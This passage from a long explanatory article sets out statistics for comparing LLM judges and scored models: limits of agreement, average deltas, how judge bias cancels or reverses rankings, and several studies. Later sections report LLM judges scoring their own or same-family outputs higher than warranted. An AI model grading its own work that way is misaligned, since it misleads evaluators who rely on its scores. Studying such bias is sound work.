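Correlation also depends on how varied the items are. In the same data, it was 0.88 for people below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 for those above, both lower than for the whole group. For the same reason, a model and a judge will usually correlate better on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers than on answers of similar quality, even if the gap between their scores is the same. Correlation doesn't detect a difference in scale either. Altman and Bland point out in *Assessing agreement between methods of measurement*, a later look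 back at their work, that doubling all of one instrument's readings would leave the correlation unchanged.

The acceptable width of the limits depends on the use, and Bland and Altman recommend deciding it in advance. In another of their examples, two ways of measuring oxygen in the blood differed by 0.42 percentage points on average, with limits of −2.0 and 2.8. The average difference was statistically significant, but the limits were narrow enough for one method to replace the other. An evaluator might likewise accept a model with an average delta of +0.3 and narrow limits, but reject one with an average of 0 and wide limits.

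The limits assume that the deltas are roughly normal and that their average and spread do not change with the size of the scores. Language model scores often fit the first assumption poorly because they are whole numbers on a short scale. To check the second, Bland and Altman plot each difference against the mean of the two measurements. They warn against plotting it against either measurement alone, because the difference is related to each measurement, and that alone can produce a trend.

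Model B's deltas show how this happens. They are +4, −3, +3 and −4 when ordered by the judge's score, so B seems lenient on the answer the judge scored lowest and harsh on the one it scored highest. When ordered by the mean of the two scores, they are −3, +4, −4 and +3, with no downward trend. With more items, such a plot can also show whether a few extreme disagreements account for most of the spread.

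### Small averages and wide disagreement

Abdoli and colleagues tested five LLM judges on questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. Native speakers wrote the questions and graded 302 answers from three models. An answer earned points for what it got right and lost points for its errors. Its score was the total as a percentage of the points available, and could fall below zero. The judges then applied the same rubrics without seeing the human verdicts.

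The first two columns of figures in the table come from the study, and the last two are calculated from them. Adding the signed error to the mean absolute difference and halving the result gives the amount by which the judge scored above the human grader, averaged over all answers. Subtracting the signed error instead of adding it gives the amount by which the judge scored below the human grader, averaged the same way. All figures are in percentage points.

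| Judge | Signed error | Mean absolute difference | Too high | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.12 | 10.21 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.32 | 10.61 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.10 | 11.35 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.56 | 12.42 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.01 | 13.03 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Grok 4.3's signed error was the second closest to zero, after GPT-5.4's, but its mean absolute difference was the largest of the five models. It overscored and underscored substantially, and these errors largely cancelled out, so Abdoli and colleagues describe its grading as erratic rather than biased. Claude Opus 4.7 had three times Grok's signed error, but its scores were closer to the human ones on average, and its errors were mostly in one direction. Even GPT-5.4, with a signed error close to zero, differed from the human grader by an average of about 10 points per answer.

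These results also count against Abdoli and colleagues' argument that leniency and a large absolute difference are the same failure on rubrics with many penalties, since a judge that overlooks errors scores too high. That may hold for Claude and Qwen, but not for Grok. The comparison between judges is approximate. Only one person graded each answer, and Grok and Gemini each graded only about 200 answers because no judge graded answers from its own provider's model.

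A study of search results also found a small average difference but wide disagreement. *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4's relevance labels for passages with those of human experts, on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). The average difference was about 0.28, with limits of agreement from about −2.1 to 1.62. These limits imply a standard deviation of about 0.95, more than three times the average. Since labels are whole numbers, GPT-4 and the experts could easily differ by two points on this four-point scale.

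Rahmani and colleagues give the bias as 0.28, then call it a "small negative bias" and say that GPT-4 was more lenient. The average must lie halfway between the limits. Their midpoint is −0.24, close to −0.28 given that the figures are approximate, so the average was negative. The paper doesn't state which label was subtracted, but if GPT-4 was more lenient, they must have subtracted GPT-4's label from the human label. A reader who took 0.28 as positive and assumed the same subtraction would conclude that GPT-4 was stricter than the experts.

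Overall, GPT-4 used each of the four labels about as often as the experts did. Similar label frequencies, like equal averages, are not evidence of agreement on particular passages. GPT-4 chose 0 less often than the experts and 1 more often, but it also chose 3 slightly less often. It was therefore lenient only in the lower part of the scale, and the average of 0.28 doesn't describe the top.

The judges in Saklad and colleagues' study show a different combination, with high correlation and a clear offset. The average differences below are as printed in the study, and their direction is uncertain. The limits are calculated from the averages and standard deviations. Scores range from 0 to 1.

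| Pair of judges | Outputs | Correlation | Average difference | Standard deviation | Limits of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 | 959 | 0.820 | +0.004 | 0.120 | −0.23 to +0.24 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash | 595 | 0.895 | −0.122 | 0.090 | −0.30 to +0.05 |
| DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 Flash | 463 | 0.782 | −0.116 | 0.134 | −0.38 to +0.15 |

DeepSeek R1 would be the best substitute for DeepSeek v3.2 by average difference, since their average scores are almost the same. But Gemini's scores follow v3.2's more closely from one output to the next. After a correction of 0.122, Gemini would be the better substitute, because its differences from v3.2 would have limits of about ±0.18, compared with ±0.24 for R1. The mean scores of the ten models tested ranged only from 0.295 to 0.535, so switching to Gemini halfway through without the correction could shift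 a model's score by about half that range.

### When the average is the right figure

An average delta is what an evaluator needs to correct a constant offset. Bland and Altman recommend subtracting the average difference from the new instrument's readings, and the same works for a compared model. How much this helps depends on what remains afterwards. The mean squared delta splits exactly into two parts:

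mean of the squared deltas = (average delta)² + variance of the deltas

The variance here divides by n rather than n − 1. Subtracting the average delta removes the squared average delta from the mean squared delta and leaves the variance. The offset accounts for all of model A's mean squared delta of 1 and none of model B's 12.5.

Sunkavalli's results include two judges much like A and B. Twelve LLM judges scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, a Brazilian school exam marked from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average differences from those scores ranged from +30 for Llama 3.3 70B to −189 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The root mean square error was 183 points for Llama and 243 for Sonnet. Subtracting each judge's average difference from its scores would reduce Llama's error only to about 180, the highest of the twelve, but would reduce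 Sonnet's to about 153, the lowest.

In practice, an evaluator has to estimate the offset on some essays and apply it to others. When Sunkavalli did this with 100 human-scored essays, the average error across the judges fell from 191 points to 160. Using only ten essays reduced it to 167. The remaining error was too large for decisions about individual students. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, meaning that their human scores were passing. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

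Applying one correction to all items also assumes that the offset is constant. On the ENEM essays, judges scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points higher than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points lower. Part of this pattern is the artefact that Bland and Altman warned about, because the human scores were used both to sort the essays and to calculate the differences. To avoid this, Sunkavalli used four sets of English essays with two human raters each, sorted the essays by one rater's scores and compared the judges with the other rater. In two sets, the judges were still harsher on better essays. One set showed no such pattern, and in the last the judges were more lenient on better essays. Anyone using a single correction therefore has to check whether it is enough for their kind of material.

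The average delta is also the right figure when only the mean of a group matters. Model B's mean over the four answers is 6.5, the same as the judge's, so an evaluator who needed only that mean could have used either set of scores. Another four answers might give a different result, since an average of widely scattered deltas is uncertain. Averaging reduces scatter, but it can't remove an offset that all the items share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between human and LLM ratings of single responses ranged from 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness. The correlations were substantially higher when the researchers compared the mean ratings of the 25 models.

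A constant offset doesn't affect rankings as long as the same judge scores everything. *M-GATE* uses this argument to defend its panel of three LLM judges, which scored lower than people overall. But the offset varied with the language. On a five-point scale, it was −0.29 and −0.35 for two groups of languages with more data available and zero for those with the least. This variation doesn't affect the ranking if every model answers the same questions in the same languages, but a model tested mostly in the first two groups would be at a disadvantage.

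Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of individual items matches the judge's, which the average delta does not measure. Neither shows how often the two agree on decisions at a fixed threshold. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, therefore reports agreement on pass or fail as well as correlation and mean absolute difference.

An offset correction does little when a judge puts answers in the wrong order, as Tiwari's results show. Nine people and two small LLM judges scored 300 short answers from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B scored 23.0 points above the human mean on average, with a mean absolute difference of 27.7. The people agreed closely, and Llama gave the same score in all three runs on 97.3% of the answers, so random variation explains little of the disagreement between Llama and the people. Subtracting 23.0 from every Llama score would make its average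 match the human mean, but its correlation with the human scores would stay at 0.275.

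## What an average delta says about the models, and where the judge cancels out

Tiwari could attribute Llama 3 8B's 23-point offset to Llama because the reference was the average score of nine people who largely agreed. When the reference is another language model, an offset of that size could come from either model or both.

### Two biases in one number

Suppose that each item i has a correct score tᵢ, and that the compared model and the judge have constant biases bₘ and bⱼ. A positive bias means that the rater scores too high. Then

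mᵢ = tᵢ + bₘ + eᵢ

jᵢ = tᵢ + bⱼ + fᵢ

The terms eᵢ and fᵢ are noise, which varies from item to item and averages out over many items. Subtracting the judge's score from the model's removes the correct score, so

average delta = bₘ − bⱼ + (mean of the eᵢ − mean of the fᵢ)

With enough items, the noise nearly vanishes and the average delta estimates the model's bias minus the judge's bias.

More items make the estimate more precise, but neither more items nor more models can separate the two biases. If every correct score were one point higher and every rater's bias one point lower, the observed scores would be the same. The scores of twelve raters can therefore show how far apart their biases are, but not which rater, if any, has a bias of zero.

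*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) sets zero by convention at the mean of a five-judge panel and measures each judge's offset from it, so the five offsets add up to zero. The paper points out that these offsets don't measure distance from the truth, because any bias that all five judges share becomes part of the panel's mean.

The judge's bias is part of every average delta, so changing the judge can change the sign. On the ENEM essays in Sunkavalli's study, Nova Lite graded 148 points below the human scores on average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 56 below, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, graded 189 below. The same Nova Lite scores therefore have an average delta of −92 with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, which makes Nova Lite look severe, and +41 with Sonnet 4.6, which makes it look lenient. The four other version changes Sunkavalli tested also shifted severity, by 19 to 125 points.

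Treating a judge's bias as constant is also a simplification. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judge designs that classified responses, and their accuracy ranged only from 92.7% to 98.3%. But on borderline ("near-agreement") items, leniency ranged from 0% for GPT-5.5 and two other models to 100% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Two judges at opposite ends of that range would have an average delta near zero on a set of clear cases and a large one on a set of borderline cases. The bias in the formula is therefore an average over the items scored and may not apply to another set.

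### Two models that score the same items

Now let models A and B score the same items as the judge. The difference between their average deltas is

(mean of A − mean of the judge) − (mean of B − mean of the judge) = mean of A − mean of B

Each model's average delta is its own mean minus the judge's mean, so the judge's mean cancels when one average delta is subtracted from another. This holds whether or not the judge is accurate and whether or not its bias is constant. In the example with four answers, A's mean is 7.5, B's is 6.5 and the judge's is 6.5, so the average deltas are +1 and 0. If the judge had given every answer a 2, the average deltas would be +5.5 and +4.5, and the gap would still be 1.

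The correct scores cancel as well, because both models scored the same answers, so the gap estimates A's bias minus B's bias. An evaluator who only wants to know which model scores higher, and by how much, doesn't need a judge.

Sunkavalli reports this cancellation as a robustness check. Measuring the twelve judges' severity from their own average instead of the human scores did not change their order or the 219-point spread between the most lenient and the most severe. For average scores, arithmetic guarantees this result. It is reassuring about comparisons between the judges, but it does not support using the human scores as the zero point.

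The judge's scores cancel only when both models score the same items. Suppose that A returns no score for the fourth answer. Its average delta over the other three is still +1, and B's over all four is still 0, but the difference between these averages no longer measures how the models differ on the same answers. On the three answers that both scored, B's average delta is +1.33, so B is the more lenient model there. An evaluator should drop the items that either model failed to score before comparing average deltas.

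The judge doesn't cancel out of the mean absolute difference, the standard deviation of the deltas or the correlation. All three depend on how the judge's scores vary from item to item, so a different judge can change the comparison between models A and B.

### Which model is closer to correct

The judge matters again when an evaluator claims that one model is more accurate than the other. Suppose the correct scores for the four answers are 5, 7, 8 and 10.

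| Rater | Scores | Mean | Bias | Average delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct scores | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 7.5 | | |
| Judge | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 6.5 | −1 | |
| Model A | 5, 7, 8, 10 | 7.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Model B | 8, 3, 10, 5 | 6.5 | −1 | 0 |

Suppose Model A scores every answer correctly, the judge is one point too severe, and Model B is also one point too severe on average. An evaluator who treats the judge as ground truth would wrongly conclude that A is too lenient and B is unbiased, but would correctly conclude that A scores one point higher than B on average.

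The general condition comes from placing the biases on a number line. If A's bias is higher than B's, a point x on the line is closer to A's bias than to B's exactly when

x > (bias of A + bias of B) / 2

Ranking two models by distance from the judge favors the one whose bias is closer to the judge's, although the model closer to correct is the one whose bias is closer to zero. The ranking is right only if the judge's bias and zero lie on the same side of the midpoint between the models' biases. In the example, the midpoint is −0.5, with zero on A's side and the judge's bias of −1 on B's side, so the ranking is reversed.

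An evaluator can't locate that midpoint without knowing the correct scores, but can calculate its distance from the judge, which is the mean of the two average deltas. If the deltas are +2.0 and +1.6, their mean is +1.8, and the ranking is wrong only if the judge scores more than 1.8 points too low. If they are +1.0 and −0.9, the mean is +0.05, and a judge that scores 0.1 points too low reverses the ranking. The ranking is therefore fairly safe when both models are far from the judge in the same direction, but a very small judge error can reverse it when they are about equally far on opposite sides.

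If the human essay scores are taken as correct, Llama 3.3 70B, with a bias of +30, is more accurate than Nova Lite, with a bias of −148. A judge would rank them correctly only if its own bias were above the midpoint, −59. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is just above it at −56, so Llama would be 86 points from its scores and Nova Lite 92. Upgrading the judge to Sonnet 4.6, at −189, would reverse the ranking, with Llama 219 points away and Nova Lite 41.

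### Changing the reference on a public leaderboard

Prolific, a company that recruits people for online research, runs an *Alignment Leaderboard* that tests language models on 37 behaviours, such as admitting uncertainty and resisting manipulation. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5, and 4 or 5 is a pass. To choose the judge, Prolific had three models score about 450 transcripts. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a mean score of 4.06, Gemini 3 Pro 4.15 and GPT-5.2 3.43.

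The table shows what happens to the differences when the reference changes. They are calculated from the published means.

| Reference | Reference mean | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.06 | 0 | +0.09 | −0.63 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.15 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.72 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.43 | +0.63 | +0.72 | 0 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
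| Mean of the three | 3.88 | +0.18 | +0.27 | −0.45 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Human evaluators | 3.67 | +0.39 | +0.48 | −0.24 | GPT-5.2 |

In every row, Gemini is 0.72 above GPT-5.2 and 0.09 above Opus, but the signs of the deltas can change with the reference. Opus looks lenient when the reference is GPT-5.2 and slightly severe when it is Gemini. GPT-5.2 is the furthest from Opus and from the panel's mean, but the closest to the human mean.

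That last result is weak evidence about GPT-5.2. The human mean comes from 50 participants who evaluated a sample of responses, so the bottom row compares averages over different items, and its figures are not average deltas. The midpoint between Gemini's and GPT-5.2's means is 3.79, only 0.12 above the human mean. If the sample contained slightly worse responses than the full set, people might have averaged more than 3.79 on all 450 transcripts, and Gemini's mean would then be closer to theirs than GPT-5.2's is.

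Prolific chose Opus as its main judge partly because Opus's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with the human scores. Opus could have that correlation and still be 0.4 points too generous. Such an offset may hardly affect the order of the models on the leaderboard, but it does affect the published pass rates, because the pass mark stays at 4 whichever judge is used. Fewer conversations would probably have passed with GPT-5.2 as the judge.

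Prolific also checked whether Opus favours models from its own developer. Opus rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated them 0.39 points higher. Constant leniency doesn't affect these differences, because it adds the same amount to both groups' scores. After also adjusting for how widely each judge spread its scores, Prolific put the favouritism at 0.01 points. The check would miss any favouritism towards Claude models that all three judges share.

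### When each model scores its own answers

In self-evaluation, the compared models score different items, and the judge no longer drops out. Let s₁ and s₂ be the amounts by which two models overrate their own answers, and let j₁ and j₂ be the amounts by which the judge overrates the same two sets of answers. The average deltas are s₁ − j₁ and s₂ − j₂, so the difference between them is

(s₁ − s₂) − (j₁ − j₂)

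Suppose both models overrate themselves by 1.0, and the judge overrates the first model's answers by 0.6 but scores the second model's correctly. The average deltas are then 0.4 and 1.0, so the second model appears to overrate itself more than twice as much as the first, entirely because of the judge's error. If the judge had overrated both sets of answers by 0.6, both average deltas would have been 0.4. The evaluator would then have correctly concluded that the models overrate themselves equally, but would have underestimated by how much.

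The evaluator can't avoid the problem by comparing the models' mean scores for their own answers, because a higher mean may reflect better answers as well as more generous scoring. The judge's scores are meant to remove the difference in quality, but they do so only to the extent that the judge treats the two targets alike. Later experiments on favouritism show that judges often fail to do this.

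Data from Zhu and colleagues show how much this can matter. Five models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, and each scored all five sets of answers, including its own, from 1 to 10. The table compares two models' mean scores for their own answers with the scores from three possible judges. The average deltas are calculated from the published means.

| Compared model | Mean for own answers | Llama 3.3 70B as judge | GPT-5.2 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
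|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | −0.37 | +1.93 | +2.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.88 | +0.90 | +1.68 | +1.20 |
| Qwen minus Gemini | −1.86 | −1.27 | +0.25 | +0.83 |

With GPT-5.2 or Claude as the judge, Qwen overrates itself more than Gemini does. With Llama as the judge, Qwen underrates itself, while Gemini still overrates itself. But when Qwen and Gemini both score Claude's answers, their means are 7.96 and 9.62, so Gemini is 1.66 points more lenient whichever judge supplies the reference.

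In *Agents-as-Peers*, Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026) used a group of models in place of a single judge. Twelve models wrote 420 questions, answered all of them and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10, which produced 55,440 scores, not counting those the models gave their own answers. For each model, the researchers took the mean score it gave its own answers and subtracted the mean score the other eleven gave them. This is an average delta with the peers as the reference. It was positive for most models, but close to zero or negative for several.

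A model can have a positive gap without favouring itself, because a model that scores every answer a point higher than its peers do will also score its own a point higher. Margalit and colleagues therefore say that their gap doesn't separate self-preference from general severity.

The researchers also measured each model's generosity, the mean score it gave the other models' answers. Higher-ranked models tended to be less generous, with a correlation of −0.685. Because there were only twelve models, the researchers treat this as a description of the group, not a general rule. Part of the correlation also follows from the design, because no model scores its own answers. This lowers a strong model's generosity, since its average leaves out some of the best answers. It also raises a harsh model's rank, since its own harsh scores don't count against it. Both effects make the correlation more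 negative, but they are small because each average leaves out only one model in twelve.

Self-scores are also a poor basis for ranking because some models grade more harshly than others. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with known answers, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.904 with their peer scores but only 0.538 with their self-scores. Nearly the same group of raters scores every model in the peer ranking, so differences in severity mostly cancel. In a ranking by self-scores, each model has a different rater, so a lenient model moves up even if its answers are no better.

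### Does the judge change the ranking of the targets?

Many evaluators want to rank the models that produced the answers. The judge's bias cancels out of that ranking if it is the same for every one of these models. Several studies have found that changing the judge changes the scores more than it changes the ranking.

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tests AI assistants that try to help before the user asks. It covers 23 combinations of a language model and the software around it, each run through simulated tasks lasting several days. Two judges, Qwen 3.8-27B and Gemini 3.8-Flash, scored the same 2,070 runs with the same prompts. Qwen is the reference here.

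| What the judges scored | Scale | Qwen's mean | Gemini's mean | Average delta | Mean absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct work, based on what the assistant had seen | 0–1 | 0.427 | 0.597 | +0.170 | 0.170 |
| Complete and usable work | 0–1 | 0.179 | 0.345 | +0.166 | 0.166 |
| Trust in the assistant | 1–5 | 3.335 | 3.201 | −0.134 | 0.324 |

On both measures of work quality, the average delta equals the mean absolute difference, so Gemini almost never scored a run lower than Qwen. On trust, Gemini scored lower on average, but the mean absolute difference is larger than the size of the average delta, so the direction varied from run to run. The judges also decided whether an assistant had dealt with an urgent task first and explicitly postponed a less urgent one. Gemini gave credit for the urgent task more often than Qwen (57.4% of runs against 31.3%) but for the postponement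 less often (8.5% against 13.1%), so neither judge was consistently more lenient.

The rankings of the 23 combinations hardly depended on the judge. The two judges' average scores for each combination, taken over its runs, had a correlation of 0.993 for task capability, 0.950 for timing and 0.980 for trust. The task capability correlation is high partly because that score includes automatic checks that are identical for both judges. The combinations also differed greatly in quality, with task capability scores from 14 to 67 out of 100, which makes them easy to rank.

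Rankings are less reliable when the models' scores are close. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that three different models came first, depending on which of the five judges scored them. Qwen 2.5 7B ranked itself joint first, although the panel ranked it last. The panel's top three models had means of 8.75, 8.72 and 8.61, so a judge that favoured one of them by 0.2 points could change the winner. In repeated subsamples, a single judge chosen at random disagreed with the whole panel about the best model 51% of the time. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, the models were further apart and the disagreement rate was 20%. Four of the five judges there ranked all five models in the same order.

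Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges across the questions, so that each scores an equal share. With the same number of judge calls, this reduced disagreement about the best model on MT-Bench from 51% to 20%. But rotation only brings the result closer to the panel's own ranking, which may also be wrong.

Margalit and colleagues corrected their ranking for each judge's severity, and no model moved by more than one place. This small change was to be expected, because eleven of the twelve judges had scored every model and their severity had already mostly cancelled out. The correction assumes one constant offset per judge, so it doesn't remove favouritism towards particular models.

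### When judge scores are enough to find the true ranking

Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied in *LLMs Judging LLMs* when a judge's scores determine the true ranking of the targets without human labels. They assume unlimited data, so noise has no effect, and a judge whose error rates are the same for every target. Such a judge may often mistake bad answers for good ones, but it does so at the same rate for every model.

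With two possible scores, pass and fail, that assumption is enough as long as the judge does better than chance. Let p be the share of a target's answers that deserve to pass, h the judge's pass rate for those answers and f its pass rate for the rest. The judge then passes a share of

f + (h − f)p

The pass rate rises with p whenever h is greater than f, so the judge's ranking matches the true one even if nobody knows h or f. For example, suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers (h = 0.9) and 20% of bad ones (f = 0.2). A target with 50% good answers then gets a pass rate of 55%, and a target with 90% good answers gets 83%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 percentage points to 28.

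Average deltas can still mislead in this case. A compared model that made no errors would pass 50% of the first target's answers and 90% of the second's, so its average deltas against this judge would be −5 and +7 percentage points. It would look strict with the first target and lenient with the second, although the judge has the same error rates for both.

Vossler and colleagues also cover judges that score their own answers differently from other models' answers. With two score levels, the ranking can still be recovered if there are at least two judges and four targets, and each judge's error rates are the same for all the other models.

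With three or more levels, constant error rates are no longer enough in general. Vossler and colleagues prove this geometrically, and a small example also shows it. Suppose a judge scores two targets from 1 to 3.

| | Target X | Target Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's scores | 80% 1s, 20% 2s | 60% 1s, 40% 3s |
| Judge's mean | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| True mean if the judge is always right | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| True mean if the judge gives a 1 to 80% of answers that deserve a 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

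In the last row, all of X's answers deserve a 2, and the judge marks most of them down. It makes no mistakes on answers that deserve a 1 or a 3, so Y's scores are correct. Both explanations fit the judge's scores perfectly, and each has the same error rates for both targets, but they rank X and Y in opposite orders. More scores from this judge would not show which explanation is true. Constant error rates produce a different average bias for each target, depending on its mix of good and bad answers, whereas a constant bias in points would have preserved the order.

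By the theorem, some rankings are unrecoverable, but not necessarily all. Vossler and colleagues therefore tested five benchmarks by letting the judges' assumed error rates differ more and more between targets. On three of them, the estimated rankings barely changed, with correlations above 0.95 with the originals. The correlation fell to 0.86 on Omni-MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems scored on three levels, where many models had similar scores, and to 0.77 on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge whose answers are either right or wrong. Scoring answers only as right or wrong therefore offers little protection if the judge makes different mistakes for different models.

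## Judge errors that favour some models or are shared with them

A judge's mistakes can depend on which model produced the output. The best-known case is favouritism, where a judge scores some outputs too high, often its own or those of related models. A judge can also make the same mistakes as the models being compared, and other scores or opinions in its prompt can influence its scores.

These errors move a delta in different ways. Suppose that an answer deserves a 6.

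| Situation | Judge's score | Compared model's score | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are correct | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The judge favours the target by one point | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Both make the same one-point mistake | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The judge sees an unrelated low score and marks the answer down | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| The model scores two points too high, and the judge sees its score and moves halfway towards it | 7 | 8 | +1 |

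If the judge favours a target model, every compared model's average delta for that target falls, so accurate models look severe. Mistakes that the judge shares with a compared model bring that model's deltas closer to zero. Including scores in the judge's prompt can have either effect. In the last row, the delta would have been +2 if the judge had not seen the model's score.

### Measuring self-preference and family preference

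Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. Family preference is the same tendency towards the outputs of related models, such as earlier models from the same developer. To measure either, researchers have to separate it from the quality of the answers and from the judge's general leniency.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, do this in a single regression:

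judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the answer) + λ (if a related model wrote it) + η + noise

Here, α is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, β is how strongly its scores follow the human ones, and η adjusts for the dimension. γ is self-preference, and λ is family preference. For example, let β be 0.8, γ be 0.25 and the other terms be zero. If people score two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other. A compared model that agreed with the people would have a delta of −0.15 on the first answer and +0.10 on the second. These deltas differ by 0.25, which is γ.

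Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on six dimensions. Three trained people scored each answer with the same rubric. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human scores warranted. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness to the source text. All the GPT and Claude judges favoured other models from their own family, but the Llama and Mistral judges did not.

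These effects were small, but so were the differences between models. Most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. If GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.02 apart, the self-preference, which was about as large, could decide which of them ranks first.

The regression uses human scores to measure quality, so if people miss a real difference between answers, the estimate of γ can include it. The human scores in this study were noisy by one measure, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.28 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although all three people gave the same score 81% of the time. A judge bias that people don't share, such as giving higher scores to long answers, could also distort γ, but controlling for length hardly changed the results. The pattern also held when the researchers replaced the human scores with the average scores of one family of judges and removed that family's own answers.

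A smaller comparison shows how uncertain a judge's preference for its own model family can be. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, people used GPT or Claude models to make images, job application messages and joke acronyms. GPT-5 and three human raters scored 54 submissions per task on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Models that helped with the work | GPT-5's mean | Human mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
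| GPT family | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude family | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

With GPT-5 as the judge, a compared model that gave exactly the same scores as the human raters would look about twice as severe on the GPT family's work as on the other work, with average deltas of −0.33 and −0.15. But the difference of 0.18 was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the human raters agreed only modestly with one another. GPT-5 was also the only judge, so even if the difference is real, a judge from another family might have shown it too, for instance if language models in general overrate the style of GPT-assisted work.

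### How much self-preference remains after controls

A judge that prefers its own answer is sometimes right to do so. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, general knowledge and programming tasks with checkable answers. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. On the mathematics problems, when the largest Qwen2.5 model chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

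Both figures can be high because the judge's own answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge answers 95 of 100 such problems correctly and votes for itself on all 95. If it also votes for itself on four of the five it got wrong, 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, yet it favours its own answer in 80% of the cases where that answer is wrong. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced these wrong votes.

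A judge might also vote for its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it, regardless of who wrote the answer. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that the judge had answered wrongly or less well than another model, and measured the probability that it voted for its own answer. As a baseline, they replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from a third model and measured the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They count only the difference between the two probabilities as self-preference.

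Across 37,448 queries, the baseline removed an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and only 51% of the original findings stayed statistically significant. On the mathematics problems, measured self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0% for Qwen2.5-72B and from 30.6% to −5.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. Self-preference persisted more often on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where seven of 11 models still showed a significant effect.

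The baseline may remove too much. If the third model made the same mistake as the judge, the judge has the same reason to vote for either answer, so the difference between the probabilities is near zero. Votes that the baseline fully explains are also still wrong. A judge that is fooled by any wrong answer to a hard question has no self-preference, but it will overrate the targets that get the most hard questions wrong. Compared models that catch those mistakes will then have negative average deltas.

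These two studies used pairwise votes and mostly models from 2024. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment with newer models and numerical scores. It gave the judges no model-written text, to rule out recognition by writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence, without being told which model had made each one.

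Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher than the rest on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at +1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked its selections among the best. Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored their own selections 0.67 and 0.90 points lower than the rest. After adjusting for each judge's severity and the quality of each model's selections, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of +0.18. This average fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly every selection one of two adjacent scores.

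An individual judge can show self-preference even when the average across judges is zero. When Chae and colleagues let self-preference vary by judge, its standard deviation was between 0.41 and 0.63 points, depending on the quality, so an evaluator who relies on one judge still has to check that judge. Their task also removed style and wording, which judges could be favouring in ordinary text.

### The effect of a label

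Chae and colleagues then paired selections that a judge had scored similarly, one its own and one another model's. The judge scored each selection again under two labels, "your own selection" and "another language model", so each label was false half of the time. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with the other label, while the selection's actual source had no significant effect.

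All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but they differed in how their scores changed from the earlier ones they gave without labels. The table shows five of the judges.

| Judge | Change with "your own selection" | Change with "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 |
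| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |

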